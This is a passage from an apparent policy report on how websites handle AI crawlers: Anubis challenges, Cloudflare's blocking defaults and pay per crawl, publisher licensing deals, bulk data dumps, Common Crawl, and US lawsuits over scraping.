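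|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | $0.43 | 3.3 seconds |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | $6.94 | 52 seconds |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | $111 | 14 minutes |

Ormandy concludes that the proof of work requires far too little computation to deter an AI company. He estimated that the free server could gain a week's access to 11,508 sites in about six minutes. A commenter on flexagoon's *You Don't Need Anubis* adds that proof of work suits passwords better, because someone guessing a password has to do the work for millions of wrong guesses and its owner does it for one correct entry, whereas a crawler and a reader do about the same work for each pass.

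At the default setting, the calculation is unlikely to be prohibitively expensive for scrapers. Even a scraper that discards its pass and repeats the calculation on every page spends 43 cents per million pages. On kernel.org, where a commit page takes about 0.65 seconds to build, the site would still do about 20 times as much computing as the crawler. Some defenders dispute the cost, and Slashdot's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers* quotes the argument that the calculation is trivial for one reader but prohibitively expensive for a scraper visiting millions of sites.

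Anubis stops most scrapers because they never attempt its calculation. Duke University Libraries adopted it in June 2025 because bots tend not to run the JavaScript it needs, while ordinary browsers pass without the reader doing anything. On one site, Anubis issued about 468,000 challenges in about six hours, and visitors solved 1,479 of them (0.3%) in 367 milliseconds on average, according to a developer's blog, Ramblings of a Tampa engineer (2026). An Anubis user at Journal.fi, a Finnish platform for scholarly journals, reported that traffic fell by 60–70% and that no reader had complained of being shut out.

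These results suggest that Anubis mainly tests whether a visitor is running a modern browser, and a scraper can pass by running one. If each challenge takes 0.367 seconds, as on the developer's site, a million of them use 102 hours of processor time and cost about $5, not counting the cost of loading the pages. That is cheap, so the protection depends on scraper operators not bothering to solve the challenges. The code-hosting site Codeberg reported in August 2025 that many AI scrapers could now solve them, although it still found Anubis useful.

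In *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis*, Iaso describes a new calculation that needs a lot of memory as well as processor time. Site owners can turn it on in the next version. It should reduce the advantage of fast servers, which can otherwise run many small calculations at once, but it may also be harder for cheap phones, which have little memory to spare.

### Cloudflare's categories and defaults

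Cloudflare's customers can refuse AI traffic without running any such program. Since July 2026, all customers, including those on the free plan, have been able to set separate rules for three categories. Search covers search crawlers of every kind, Training covers training crawlers, and Agent covers user-triggered fetchers and assistants that operate a browser. Customers can block each category on all pages, only on pages with advertisements, or not at all.

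On 15 September 2026, Cloudflare changed its default settings for new domains. The new defaults block Training and Agent crawlers on pages with advertisements and allow Search crawlers on all pages. Lee and Becker reason in *Your site, your rules* that an advertisement shows that the owner wants a person to see the page.

That reasoning is sound for training crawlers but less certain for agents, since ChatGPT sent Glasp's site nearly as many visits as it made live fetches. One site is limited evidence, but a new publisher that keeps the default may be blocking a source of visitors on the pages that earn money from them.

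The effect on combined crawlers caused more alarm. Cloudflare originally planned to block Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot on sites that refuse training. According to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, the plan also applied to the company's older one-click option, "Block AI bots". A site could have dropped out of Google's results if its owner had clicked that option to avoid AI training and then missed the notices.

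About 17% of Cloudflare's sites refuse training, and more than 20% of web domains are behind Cloudflare. The plan could therefore have affected up to about 3% of the web if Cloudflare had not offered the no-training request in robots.txt instead.

### How much power this gives Cloudflare

Cloudflare assigns each crawler to a category and gives the label Verified to bots whose operators identify themselves honestly and don't abuse their access. It blocks unverified bots by default. Verified bots used to get in automatically, but since July the customer must also allow their category. Cloudflare denies the label to bots that reproduce pages in full. According to *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* (Rijo, 2026), it also plans to lower the trust score of Verified bots that ignore robots.txt or 429 replies, but has set no date.

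Site owners benefit from some of this power because AI companies have more reason to listen to Cloudflare than to a single blogger. Customers can override the defaults, and some competitors have different policies. Amazon's firewall automatically admits AI agents with verified signatures (AWS, 2025), so the same signed agent may be allowed into a site that uses it but blocked from a new Cloudflare site with advertisements.

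The danger is that Cloudflare sets the terms and also profits from them by selling bot management and a way to charge crawlers. An operator that disagrees with how Cloudflare classifies its crawler has to persuade Cloudflare or ask each customer for an exception. *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (Montti, 2026) reports that Google, Shopify and several browser makers backed PACT, another Cloudflare protocol for trust in AI agents, in June 2026.

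The IETF group's *DRAFT Charter* warned early of this risk of new "choke points" around the identity of programs that are not browsers, and under the approved charter the group is to avoid architectural bottlenecks. Web Bot Auth itself doesn't require a CDN. Illyes, for example, has published a module that lets an Apache web server check signatures. But an owner learns nothing about a crawler's operator from a valid signature from an unfamiliar domain, so most owners will need someone else's list of operators to trust. A bottleneck is more likely to form around those lists than around the signatures.

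### Who else the defences shut out

Site owners can easily block web archives by accident, because archives fetch whole sites as scrapers do. The documentation for Anubis calls the program "a bit of a nuclear response" and warns that it may block the Internet Archive. Iaso meant owners to start with strict settings and then relax them, but many keep the defaults, which also interfere with feed readers, according to Tigris Data. If a block keeps an archive from saving a page, that version may be lost for good once the owner edits or deletes it.

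Allowlists can prevent some of this harm. The OAPEN Library, which offers free academic books, runs Anubis with exceptions for scholarly indexers, search engines and research tools, according to *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*. These exceptions help services that OAPEN knows about, but a doctoral student who writes a crawler to study a few thousand websites looks like any other small scraper and would have to ask each site for permission. Web Bot Auth could let sites verify the student's crawler, but it wouldn't give them a reason to trust it.

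Filtering can affect human researchers too. Duke's libraries show the Anubis check to people outside the university's network, so outside scholars are more likely to see it than Duke's own students. The user at Journal.fi said that filtering also changes the visitor statistics people use to judge journals. Traffic fell by 60–70%, so this year's figures are not comparable with last year's.

The choice of challenge matters greatly to disabled readers. A picture puzzle can shut out a blind person, whereas Anubis requires no action from the reader. But Anubis needs JavaScript, and some people use simple text browsers that lack it. Ormandy lost access to kernel.org for this reason. Blocks on agents can also exclude people who rely on an AI assistant to read or operate web pages, and Cloudflare's default for new domains makes no exception for such use.

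New search engines face the highest barrier. On the developer's site, Anubis let about 101,000 requests through without a challenge, and about 60,000 of them came from Googlebot. On every site that runs Anubis, a new engine's crawler would have to solve the challenge or ask the owner for an exception. Google avoids this because owners depend on the visitors it sends and most filters recognise its crawler.

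*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for sites to admit bots up to a set rate without tying each request to a particular sender. This could let in small operators that lack a well-known name, but the proposal was only a draft as of July 2026.

Owners are unlikely to notice most of this harm in their own figures. In the developer's six hours, visitors left about 466,500 challenges unsolved. If only 500 of those were served to people, and everyone who passed was also a person, Anubis would have turned away a quarter of the site's human visitors, yet the share of challenges solved would still have been 0.3%.

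## Charging for access and supplying data in bulk

A site that can identify and block a crawler can also offer access for a fee. This appeals to publishers that would rather sell their articles than withhold them. But operators of disguised scrapers won't pay, so charging depends on the same defences as blocking. Sites can also supply their pages in bulk, which gives developers less reason to crawl them.

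### Two prices for one page

Arguments about payment often confuse a fee that covers the cost of serving a page with a fee for the value of its content. If a site serves a graphics card review from a stored copy, each fetch costs it 0.002 cents at the price used earlier. A fee of that size would reimburse the site for serving the crawler.

A fee for the content would be much higher. Suppose an assistant fetches the review once and uses it in 100 answers, and five of the people who asked would otherwise have opened the page. At two cents a visitor, the site loses ten cents, or 5,000 times what it spent serving the page.

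If the publisher can keep the assistant from using the review, it should accept no less than ten cents. But TollBit (2026) reports that advanced scraping services charge up to $22.50 per 1,000 pages, or 2.25 cents a page. An AI company that is willing to use such a service and doesn't fear a lawsuit has little reason to pay the publisher ten cents. If the publisher can't stop the scraper, it loses the five visits anyway and is better off taking any price above 0.002 cents. A site's ability to block crawlers may therefore affect the price it can charge as much as the quality of its reviews does.

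### How pay per crawl works

In July 2025 Cloudflare launched pay per crawl, a scheme in which a crawler pays a set price for each page it fetches. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes the process:

1. The site owner sets a price and decides whether to admit each crawler for free, charge it or block it. The crawler's operator registers a public key and a payment account with Cloudflare.
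2. The crawler requests a page. Cloudflare answers with the status code 402, "Payment Required", and states the price in a header.
3. The crawler requests the page again, this time with a header that accepts the price and a Web Bot Auth signature that proves who is making the offer.
4. Cloudflare sends the page and confirms the charge. It later adds up the charges, bills the operator and pays the publisher.

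For a page that costs one cent, as in the example from Cloudflare's *Crawl pages*, the three price headers are:

```
crawler-price: USD 0.01         # server's 402 response
crawler-exact-price: USD 0.01   # crawler's second request
crawler-charged: USD 0.01       # server's 200 response
```

A crawler can skip the extra request by stating in its first request the most it will pay. If the owner's price is lower, the crawler pays only that price. Since December 2025, the signature must also cover the price header, so nobody can alter the offer on its way to Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025) announced this change, along with a way for crawlers to see a list of participating sites and for owners to leave some pages free.

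According to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl FAQ*, an operator pays again each time its crawler fetches the same page, but pays nothing for error responses. Site owners can't set different prices for different crawlers.

If a site owner charges a crawler whose operator has no account, the crawler receives the 402 response instead of the page. Charging then has the same effect as blocking, including any loss of visitors or citations. *Charging AI Bots Decides Which Agents Can Still Cite You* (Manic, 2026) makes this point about the charging tools that Cloudflare and Amazon now sell.

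Nobody outside Cloudflare knows how much money the scheme has raised. Sixteen months after the launch, it was still in closed beta, and Cloudflare had neither named a paying crawler nor published its share of the fees. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) takes these details from a guide by Prebid, which develops widely used advertising software. The $0.001 in the title is Cloudflare's minimum price, which is 50 times the cost of serving a stored page but a hundredth of the publisher's loss in the graphics card example.

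### Why Cloudflare turned to paying for answers

The number of fetches is a reasonable guide to what a crawler costs a site, but a poor guide to what the content is worth. If a site charges one cent per fetch, a page that a crawler fetches once and an assistant cites in thousands of answers earns one cent, while a page that a crawler fetches 1,000 times and nobody uses earns $10.

Cloudflare began turning pay per crawl into "Pay Per Use" in July 2026 because of this mismatch, according to Conroy in *Making AI search smarter*. Cloudflare is testing the idea with two companies that sell search to AI developers. Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their content appears in its search results and shows them which queries led there. With You.com, an AI agent can buy a single piece of premium content when it needs it. Conroy calls the project an experiment and gives no figures for payments.

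Payment per answer is harder for publishers to check than pay per crawl. Under pay per crawl, they can compare each charge with a request in their own logs. But they cannot see how often an AI service uses a stored copy to answer questions, so under payment per answer they have to trust the buyer's count.

*Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that Google's pilot pays publishers when their content "significantly" contributes to an answer from Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode. Each publisher sees a monthly sum, with no explanation of how Google calculated it. Google has approached at least dozens of publishers, and small and mid-sized ones have shown more interest than large ones.

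Some publishers' representatives still prefer payment by value. In Digiday's *WTF is pay per 'demonstrated' value in AI content licensing?*, Paul Bannister of Raptive, which sells advertising for independent websites, calls it the most complicated model but "by far the best", because publishers earn more when the AI company does. That is a good argument for the principle, but publishers can't know whether the payment is fair unless they can audit the result.

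### Who pays publishers, and how much

The largest reported payments come from direct deals:

| Scheme | What the buyer pays for | Known buyers | Reported price or payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct deals | Whatever the contract covers | OpenAI, Google, Meta and others | News Corp: over $250 million in five years |
| Pay per crawl | Each successful fetch | None named | At least 0.1 cents a page |
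| Pay Per Use trials | Search results or single items | Ceramic.ai, You.com | None |
| TollBit's paywall | Access to summarise or display a page | None named in its 2026 totals | None in its 2026 totals |
| Internet Licensing Collective | Use of its members' content in AI answers | Yahoo | Undisclosed share of revenue |
| Microsoft's marketplace | Use of content in AI products | Microsoft, Yahoo | None |
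| Google's pilot | A significant contribution to an answer | Google | Monthly sums shown only to each publisher |

News Corp's deal with OpenAI is worth about $50 million a year. At Cloudflare's minimum price, a publisher would need 50 billion paid fetches a year to earn as much. TollBit's *Monetize AI companies that scrape your website for free* reports just over 22 billion AI page scrapes in the first half of 2026 across all the sites TollBit monitors, a rate of roughly 44 billion a year. OpenAI is evidently paying for more than page fetches. Such a contract can cover training, use of the archive and display of articles, and it reduces the risk of a lawsuit.

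Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. They work for Cloudflare and credit its blocking tools with giving publishers leverage, a claim that suits the company and that they do not test. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, thought in October that the big deals were slowing down, but a month later Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, reported another multi-year agreement.

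TollBit offers an automated version for publishers that can't negotiate such a contract. According to TollBit's *Bot & agent paywall*, an owner sets one rate for summarising a page and another for displaying it in full, and can vary the price by bot, page, keyword or time. TollBit pays publishers monthly. In the first half of 2026, it directed more than 2.6 billion AI bot requests to its paywall, but its totals don't show how many of those requests were paid for.

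If bots had paid 0.1 cents for each of those requests, TollBit would have collected $2.6 million. Split equally, that would have given each of about 3,900 publishers, the number in its recent sample, roughly $670 for six months. At 2.25 cents, the top price for scraping, each would have received about $15,000. Actual payments are probably much lower, since a bot can leave when it meets a paywall.

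Yahoo became the first licensee of the RSL Collective, which is changing its name to the Internet Licensing Collective, in November 2026. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, reports that Yahoo pays a single fee to use members' content in Scout, its AI search engine. The fee is tied to revenue, but the collective's co-founder Doug Leeds would not disclose the amount.

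The collective then divides the fee according to use. Under the rules Deck (2026) quotes in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, a publisher may get less when an AI product only checks a fact against its article. Seyfferth (2026) reports in *Yahoo Scout wird erster Kunde des Lizenzkollektivs ILC* that more than 3,000 media brands take part.

Yahoo has decided to pay, but it was one of RSL's early backers, so its decision is weak evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic would do the same.

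Yahoo is also an early customer of Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace, which Microsoft announced in February 2026. Publishers set the terms, and buyers pay according to use. Microsoft can create demand itself through its assistant, Copilot, whereas a collective of publishers has to persuade AI companies to join. *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models* (Southern, 2026) finds that the schemes also differ in how much control and reporting site owners get.

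### A pricing study without real buyers

A publisher that wants to charge crawlers must choose a price. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (Archer, Ghili and Haghpanah, 2026) tested a program called the LM Tree on 8,939 articles from HardwareLuxx, a German technology site. The data covered how often AI crawlers fetched each article over 30 days, but included no sales because HardwareLuxx did not charge crawlers.

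The researchers therefore assumed that a buyer would pay 0.4 cents for each crawler view an article had received:

willingness to pay = $0.004 × crawler views

The researchers chose a value of $0.004 per view because it made an article with the median five views worth two cents per purchase, which they considered plausible for a new market. They then simulated nine requests for each article, with small random differences in the most each buyer would pay. A buyer bought the article whenever the price was no higher than that.

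The only feedback the LM Tree receives is whether each offer led to a sale. It starts with two groups, reviews and news, and tries several prices in each. A language model then compares articles that sold at high prices with articles that sold at low ones to find a feature that separates them. The program splits the group by that feature and keeps the split if the two new groups have different best prices. Reviews were split by whether they mentioned a high-end graphics card, and news by whether it involved a product worth at least $1,000.

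The researchers let each pricing rule learn on 7,210 articles and tested it on the other 1,729:

| Pricing rule | Prices it chose | Simulated revenue in the test |
|---|---|---|
| One price for everything | 5.5 cents | $160 |
| Separate prices for reviews and news | 26.3 and 2.8 cents | $179 |
| Eight editorial categories | 2.8 to 26.3 cents | $189 |
| LM Tree, four groups | 1.9 to 14.8 cents | $264 |

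The LM Tree earned 65% more than a single price did. At 5.5 cents, only about 19% of the simulated requests led to a sale, because most articles were worth less than that to the buyers.

Some of the improvement may have come from more searching rather than better grouping. In both reviews and news, the LM Tree set two prices, both lower than the single price the simpler rule chose for the whole group. The best price for a mixed group normally lies between the best prices for its parts, so the simpler rules had probably not found their best prices.

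The researchers decided in advance what the buyers would pay, so the dollar figures are not evidence of demand. If the researchers had assumed $0.0004 per view, the LM Tree would have earned about $26 instead of $264, with much the same percentage gain. The study can show that one pricing rule beats another if buyers behave as assumed, but not that any AI company would buy.

Crawler views are also a doubtful measure of value because the crawlers paid nothing for them. Conroy reports that more than half of well-behaved bots' crawl traffic goes to pages that have not changed since the last fetch. An operator that had to pay would probably keep its old copy, so the most-visited articles could lose much of their apparent demand. Archer and colleagues defend the views mainly as a realistic pattern of differences between articles, a more modest and better supported use.

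The five crawlers in the study made about 702,000 requests to HardwareLuxx in 30 days, which would have earned the site $702 at Cloudflare's minimum price if every crawler had paid. Two thirds of the requests came from PetalBot, run by the Chinese company Huawei, so the site's income would depend heavily on one buyer. OpenAI runs both GPTBot, which mostly fetched news, and OAI-SearchBot, which mostly fetched reviews. A publisher might want to charge the two different prices, but pay per crawl does not allow this.

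### Whether a market can work

The biggest obstacle for most publishers is that AI companies can get the same information elsewhere. If ten sites report the price of a new phone and one of them lets crawlers in for free, an AI company has no reason to pay the other nine. A publisher can charge more for original benchmarks or an exclusive investigation, but only until another site publishes the main findings.

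Scraped copies limit what publishers can charge, even for exclusive work. A scraper can fetch an article once and sell it to many customers at almost no extra cost. TollBit counted 1.9 billion requests that bypassed robots.txt in the first half of 2026, so many bots evidently still take pages without permission. The scraping prices are some good news for publishers, because they show that AI developers already pay for web pages. A publisher that charges one cent could be cheaper than an advanced scraping service and offer more reliable access, and it would spare the buyer some legal risk.

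Charging crawlers can cost a small site more than it earns. A site with 10,000 paid fetches a month makes $10 at Cloudflare's minimum price, while half an hour of administration at $40 an hour would cost $20. Crawler traffic can be much heavier. Amazon's crawler was fetching 117,000 pages a day from PatronView, which would bring in $117 a day at the same price, but Amazon would probably request far fewer pages if it had to pay for each one.

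A collective reduces the number of contracts needed. If 3,000 publishers each negotiated with 20 AI companies, they would need 60,000 contracts. With a collective in between, they need 3,020. The most valuable members are hard to retain, since a large publisher can keep the whole fee from a direct deal. If the strongest publishers leave, the collective has less to sell, and the small sites that need it most lose bargaining power.

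Charges also fall hardest on new AI companies, because established ones already hold pages they collected for free. A new developer would pay $1 million for a billion training pages at 0.1 cents each, or $20 million at the two-cent median in the pricing study. A new answer engine that reads ten pages per question, at one cent a page, would spend ten cents on each question before paying for the model. The Internet Governance Project's *Cloudflare Declares Content Independence* (2025) describes paid crawling as a form of data enclosure, in which private control replaces open access.

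Leeds points out that a fee tied to revenue is easier on newcomers, because a company with few customers pays little. Bandara and colleagues propose subscriptions metered by the amount of text an agent reads, alongside a free tier with rate limits, and reject a charge on every query. Revenue-based fees and metered subscriptions would both be better for competition than a flat price per page, but neither helps an academic researcher whose project has no revenue and needs millions of pages, unless publishers make an exception.

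No single model suits all these buyers and sellers, and The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content* (2026) predicts that several will coexist. The evidence so far supports direct deals for publishers with large or unusual collections. Schemes and prices exist for ordinary pages, but hardly any payments have been published.

### How bulk copies reduce the load

Bulk supply reduces the cost of serving pages because a site can prepare its data once and give all developers the same copy. Suppose that 20 developers each want all 1.5 million profiles on a site like PatronView, and that each page takes half a second to build. If they all crawl the site and it has no stored copies, the server builds 30 million pages, which takes about 4,200 core-hours and costs $208 at the earlier price. Building each page once and putting them all in a downloadable file takes 208 core-hours and costs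 about $10.

The change in the load matters more than the $198 saved. The site can build the file at night and host it elsewhere, so it needs less spare capacity, and its staff spend less time fending off crawlers. Bandwidth falls only if the file leaves out menus and other parts of the page that aren't content.

A bulk copy starts to go out of date as soon as the site makes it, so developers also need a regularly updated feed of new and changed pages. If half of a crawler's requests are for unchanged pages, a reliable feed could halve the crawler's load on the site. Cloudflare is trying to provide this information using traffic across its network. It had begun a pilot with OpenAI by July 2026, according to Digital Content Next's *The Agentic Internet Is Here* (2026).

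Wikimedia uses both methods. It offers a public stream of edits and free dumps, which are files containing the text of all its articles. Since 2021 it has also sold access to Wikimedia Enterprise, which delivers the same content in a more convenient form, with frequent updates and guaranteed service. Google became a customer in 2022, and in January 2026 Wikimedia also named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers.

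These companies pay for delivery because Wikimedia can't charge for the content. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse its text if they credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms. Enterprise brought in only about $3.4 million in the financial year to June 2024, less than 2% of the Wikimedia Foundation's revenue, but the service gives large customers a reason to stop crawling and makes them help pay for the servers they use.

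News publishers would find this harder to copy. A news site could sell a feed of its articles at cost, but it also wants to be paid for their value, and passing on a complete file is easier than scraping a website. Bulk supply therefore suits Wikipedia, government data and free software documentation better than newspapers that depend on subscriptions.

### Why some crawlers ignore the dumps

Wikimedia's dumps have not stopped the scraping. An assistant fetching one current article live has no use for a file of millions. The dumps also leave out images, and their articles are in wikitext, the code that editors write, which must be converted with specialised software into the page a reader sees.

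Developers that want only text probably prefer to use one scraping tool for every site, as Wikimedia suspects, because it is cheaper. If a programmer paid $100 an hour needed two eight-hour days to write and test software for the dump, using it would cost the developer $1,600, while pointing an existing crawler at one more site would cost almost nothing.

A small charge per fetch would make crawling Wikipedia more expensive than learning to use the dump. English Wikipedia has about seven million articles, so crawling all of them at 0.1 cents each would cost $7,000, more than four times as much as learning to use the dump. This may be the most useful role for such a charge, because it could reduce a site's load even if the site never earned anything from it. A strict rate limit could have a similar effect by making the crawl too slow. Both work only on crawlers that identify themselves, and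 a developer that buys its text from a scraper may not know that a dump exists.

### Common Crawl and the problem of a free shared copy

Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007, extends the idea of a shared copy to the whole web. Anyone can download the pages that its crawler, CCBot, collects, and each recent crawl contains more than two billion pages. A site that serves CCBot once can supply hundreds of researchers and companies without receiving a request from any of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have donated money to the project.

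Publishers object to free copies because a newspaper can't easily sell its archive to an AI company that can download much of it from Common Crawl. In November 2025 the journalist Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl's collection included millions of articles from publishers with paywalls. Reisner also found that articles remained after publishers had asked for their removal and Common Crawl had told them the work was under way.

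Common Crawl denied misleading publishers. It said its crawler, CCBot, identifies itself, obeys robots.txt, and does not log in to websites or go behind paywalls. Its director, Rich Skrenta, argued that AI systems should be allowed to read what publishers put on the open internet.

The two accounts of the paywalls can both be true. Some news sites send the whole article to every visitor and then use JavaScript to hide it from people who have not subscribed. CCBot doesn't run JavaScript, so it receives the full text without breaking in. A publisher can prevent this by sending the text only to subscribers, though that may mean rebuilding its website.

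Common Crawl has a weaker answer to publishers who want their articles removed. Deletion is difficult because it stores pages in very large archive files that it designed never to change, but publishers did not choose that design. Even deleting every page would not remove the copies that developers have already downloaded. The practical remedy for most publishers is to disallow CCBot, but that protects only future articles.

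Common Crawl's raw files keep server headers, so they would preserve an AIPREF preference. Its smaller text-only files drop those headers, so a developer who starts from them would have to go back to the raw files to find out what the owner allowed.

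## Enforcing terms in court

A site owner can sue the operator of a crawler that ignores robots.txt, gets past a block or takes pages without paying. Owners usually complain about the load on their servers and the copying of their pages, but few laws cover both. In the United States, trespass and computer-access law cover the use of the server, and copyright law covers the copying. In the European Union, copyright law permits most copying for data mining unless the owner has reserved its rights in machine-readable form.

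### Trespass and the need for harm

American website owners who object to server load have relied on trespass to chattels, an old claim that covers interference with another person's movable property. The owner must prove that the scraper's operator deliberately used the server without permission and that this caused harm.

The claim worked for eBay in 2000. Bidder's Edge, the auction-listings company, was sending eBay about 100,000 requests a day, roughly 1.5% of eBay's total. A federal judge in California ordered it to stop while the case continued. eBay had not shown that the crawling slowed its site, but the judge reasoned that if he allowed it, other companies would follow and their combined load could overwhelm eBay. The companies settled before an appeals court could review the order.

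Three years later, the California Supreme Court made such claims harder to win. Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees. The court ruled for Hamidi by four votes to three because the messages had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired their functioning. It read the eBay case as one where crawling had threatened to overload the system.

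The court also refused to count the time Intel's staff had spent trying to block the emails, because otherwise a plaintiff could create the harm it needed to prove by paying staff to prevent it. This weakens the claims of site owners, whose largest cost is often staff time. SourceHut's outages would probably count as harm, but the hours its founder spent on defences might not. PatronView's August traffic, which used perhaps $18 of bandwidth and processor time, would be a weak basis for a lawsuit.

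Even after an outage, the owner has to link the outage to the defendant. If a dozen crawlers overloaded the server together, each operator can argue that the site would have coped with its crawler alone. The eBay judge's reasoning about combined load helps the owner, but Hamidi requires at least a real threat of impairment.

### Whether a public page has a gate

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, lets victims sue someone who obtains information from a computer "without authorization". In a typical scraping case, the website owner must also prove a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down.

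The leading decision on scraping concerns hiQ, an analytics company that collected public LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter telling it to stop and blocked its access. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in 2019 and again in 2022 that hiQ had probably not broken the law, because anyone could view the profiles without logging in. That reasoning does not cover pages that require a login. The court decided only whether hiQ could keep its access while the case continued, but other scrapers have relied on the ruling.

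A lower court still found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended in December 2022 with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

Computer-access law could cover both server load and data collection because it governs access itself. After hiQ, however, owners of ordinary public pages have little recourse under it. Search Engine Journal describes Amazon's suit against Perplexity as a test of a newer question under the same law: whether an AI agent acting on a website counts as an authorized visitor.

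Robots.txt probably doesn't legally bar scrapers either. Goldman, who writes about internet law, says in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* that the file's legal effect remains unsettled. Goldman also expects scrapers to cite a recent ruling that compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign. But that comparison may help site owners slightly in a trespass case, because a sign at least tells visitors they don't have permission.

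### Contract, and where copyright displaces it

Many websites' terms of use forbid scraping. To enforce them, the website's owner must prove that the scraper's operator agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss. Agreement is easy to show if the operator opened an account, as hiQ had, but hard if its crawler only loaded public pages with a link to the terms at the bottom. A warning letter helps, since the operator can no longer say it did not know about the terms.

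A second problem is that federal copyright law displaces, or "preempts", state-law claims that amount to copyright claims. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, the owner of the social network X tried to use its terms to stop a scraping company from copying and selling public posts. X's users own the copyright in their posts, and X has only a licence to use them. Judge William Alsup dismissed the suit in May 2024. He reasoned that X was trying to create a private copyright system, with the power to forbid copying that federal law might allow. X's claims about access to its servers failed because it had not described any real harm to them.

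The lyrics site Genius had lost in a similar way in 2022. It had hidden a pattern in the apostrophes of its transcriptions and used it to catch Google displaying them, but a federal appeals court in New York ruled that copyright law displaced its contract claim. Genius also did not own the copyright in the lyrics.

According to Signal Census' *Reddit v. SerpApi*, scraping companies learned from such cases to stay logged out and collect only public data. Meta had also dropped a suit against Bright Data weeks after losing a ruling on logged-out scraping. These decisions do not bind every American court, and some judges are more willing to enforce contracts about copying.

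A website owner's terms are more likely to be enforceable if they limit the load on the server. A term such as "no more than one request a second" regulates use of the server, so copyright law is less likely to displace it than "no copying for AI training". The owner would still have to prove that the crawler's operator agreed to the terms and that breaking them caused a loss, which may be a few dollars for one fast crawler.

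Plaintiffs have also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendant profited unfairly at their expense. The judge in the publisher Ziff Davis's suit against OpenAI held that copyright law displaced this claim too, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).

### Copyright and how a company got its copies

Copyright law directly addresses copying. The plaintiff must prove that it owns the copyright and that the defendant copied the work, and must normally register an American work before suing. The main defence is fair use, which permits some copying without consent. Neither the claim nor the defence depends on how fast the crawler requested pages, so a copyright claim does not recover the cost of serving them.

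How a company obtained its copies can matter, however. In June 2025, Alsup held that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The case involved pirate book collections, so it leaves open whether ignoring robots.txt on a public website counts against fair use.

Most of the publishers' own claims over AI training are also unresolved. In June 2026, OpenAI was arguing in New York that a recent Supreme Court ruling barred four news companies from suing it for contributing to infringement, according to Law360's *Ziff Davis, Inc. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*.

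### Robots.txt is not an access control

Since 2025, some of the most important American scraping cases have relied on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998 to stop people from breaking copy protection on films and software. Section 1201 forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The copyright owner must show that visitors normally have to supply information or go through some process to get in, that the owner authorised this barrier, and that the defendant got around it.

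Ziff Davis, whose sites include CNET, IGN and Mashable, argued that robots.txt was such a measure. Judge Sidney Stein rejected the argument on 15 December 2025, in the ruling that compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign. Ziff Davis then proposed new allegations that OpenAI had encouraged site owners to use robots.txt, that its employees had found obeying the file a hindrance, and that the company had reconfigured GPTBot to bypass it.

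Three days later, Stein (2025) held in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* that the claim would fail even if all of this were true. A crawler can load the page without doing anything about robots.txt, so the file stops only operators who choose to obey it. Stein did not decide whether OpenAI had bypassed it.

The ruling matches the robots.txt standard's own disclaimer about access authorization, and it leaves Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI infringed its copyright untouched.

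### Reddit and Google sue the scrapers

A lawsuit is more promising when a crawler has to defeat a technical challenge. Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google and OpenAI. In its *Complaint* (2025), Reddit accused SerpApi, Oxylabs, AWMProxy and Perplexity of "industrial-scale" circumvention. SerpApi sells automated access to Google's search results, and Reddit alleged that Perplexity used this service to collect extracts from Reddit posts without a licence. To get them, SerpApi had to pass SearchGuard, Google's system of puzzles and JavaScript tests for telling bots from people.

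In July 2026, a federal court in New York let most of Reddit's DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity proceed. The two companies had argued that SearchGuard could not control access to pages that any person could read. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the judge compared SearchGuard to a face scanner that opens a house's door only to residents. The court also found it plausible that Perplexity had itself circumvented SearchGuard, since it allegedly set the terms of the searches and ran them.

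Under that part of the ruling, a developer that directs a third-party scraper's searches may be liable along with the scraper, even though the developer's own crawler never visits the site. A company that only buys a finished collection of pages is in a different position.

The defendants allegedly took the extracts from Google, so Reddit's servers did not carry this traffic. Reddit's case is therefore about access to copyrighted text and lost licence fees. The court dismissed its claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment because copyright law again displaced them.

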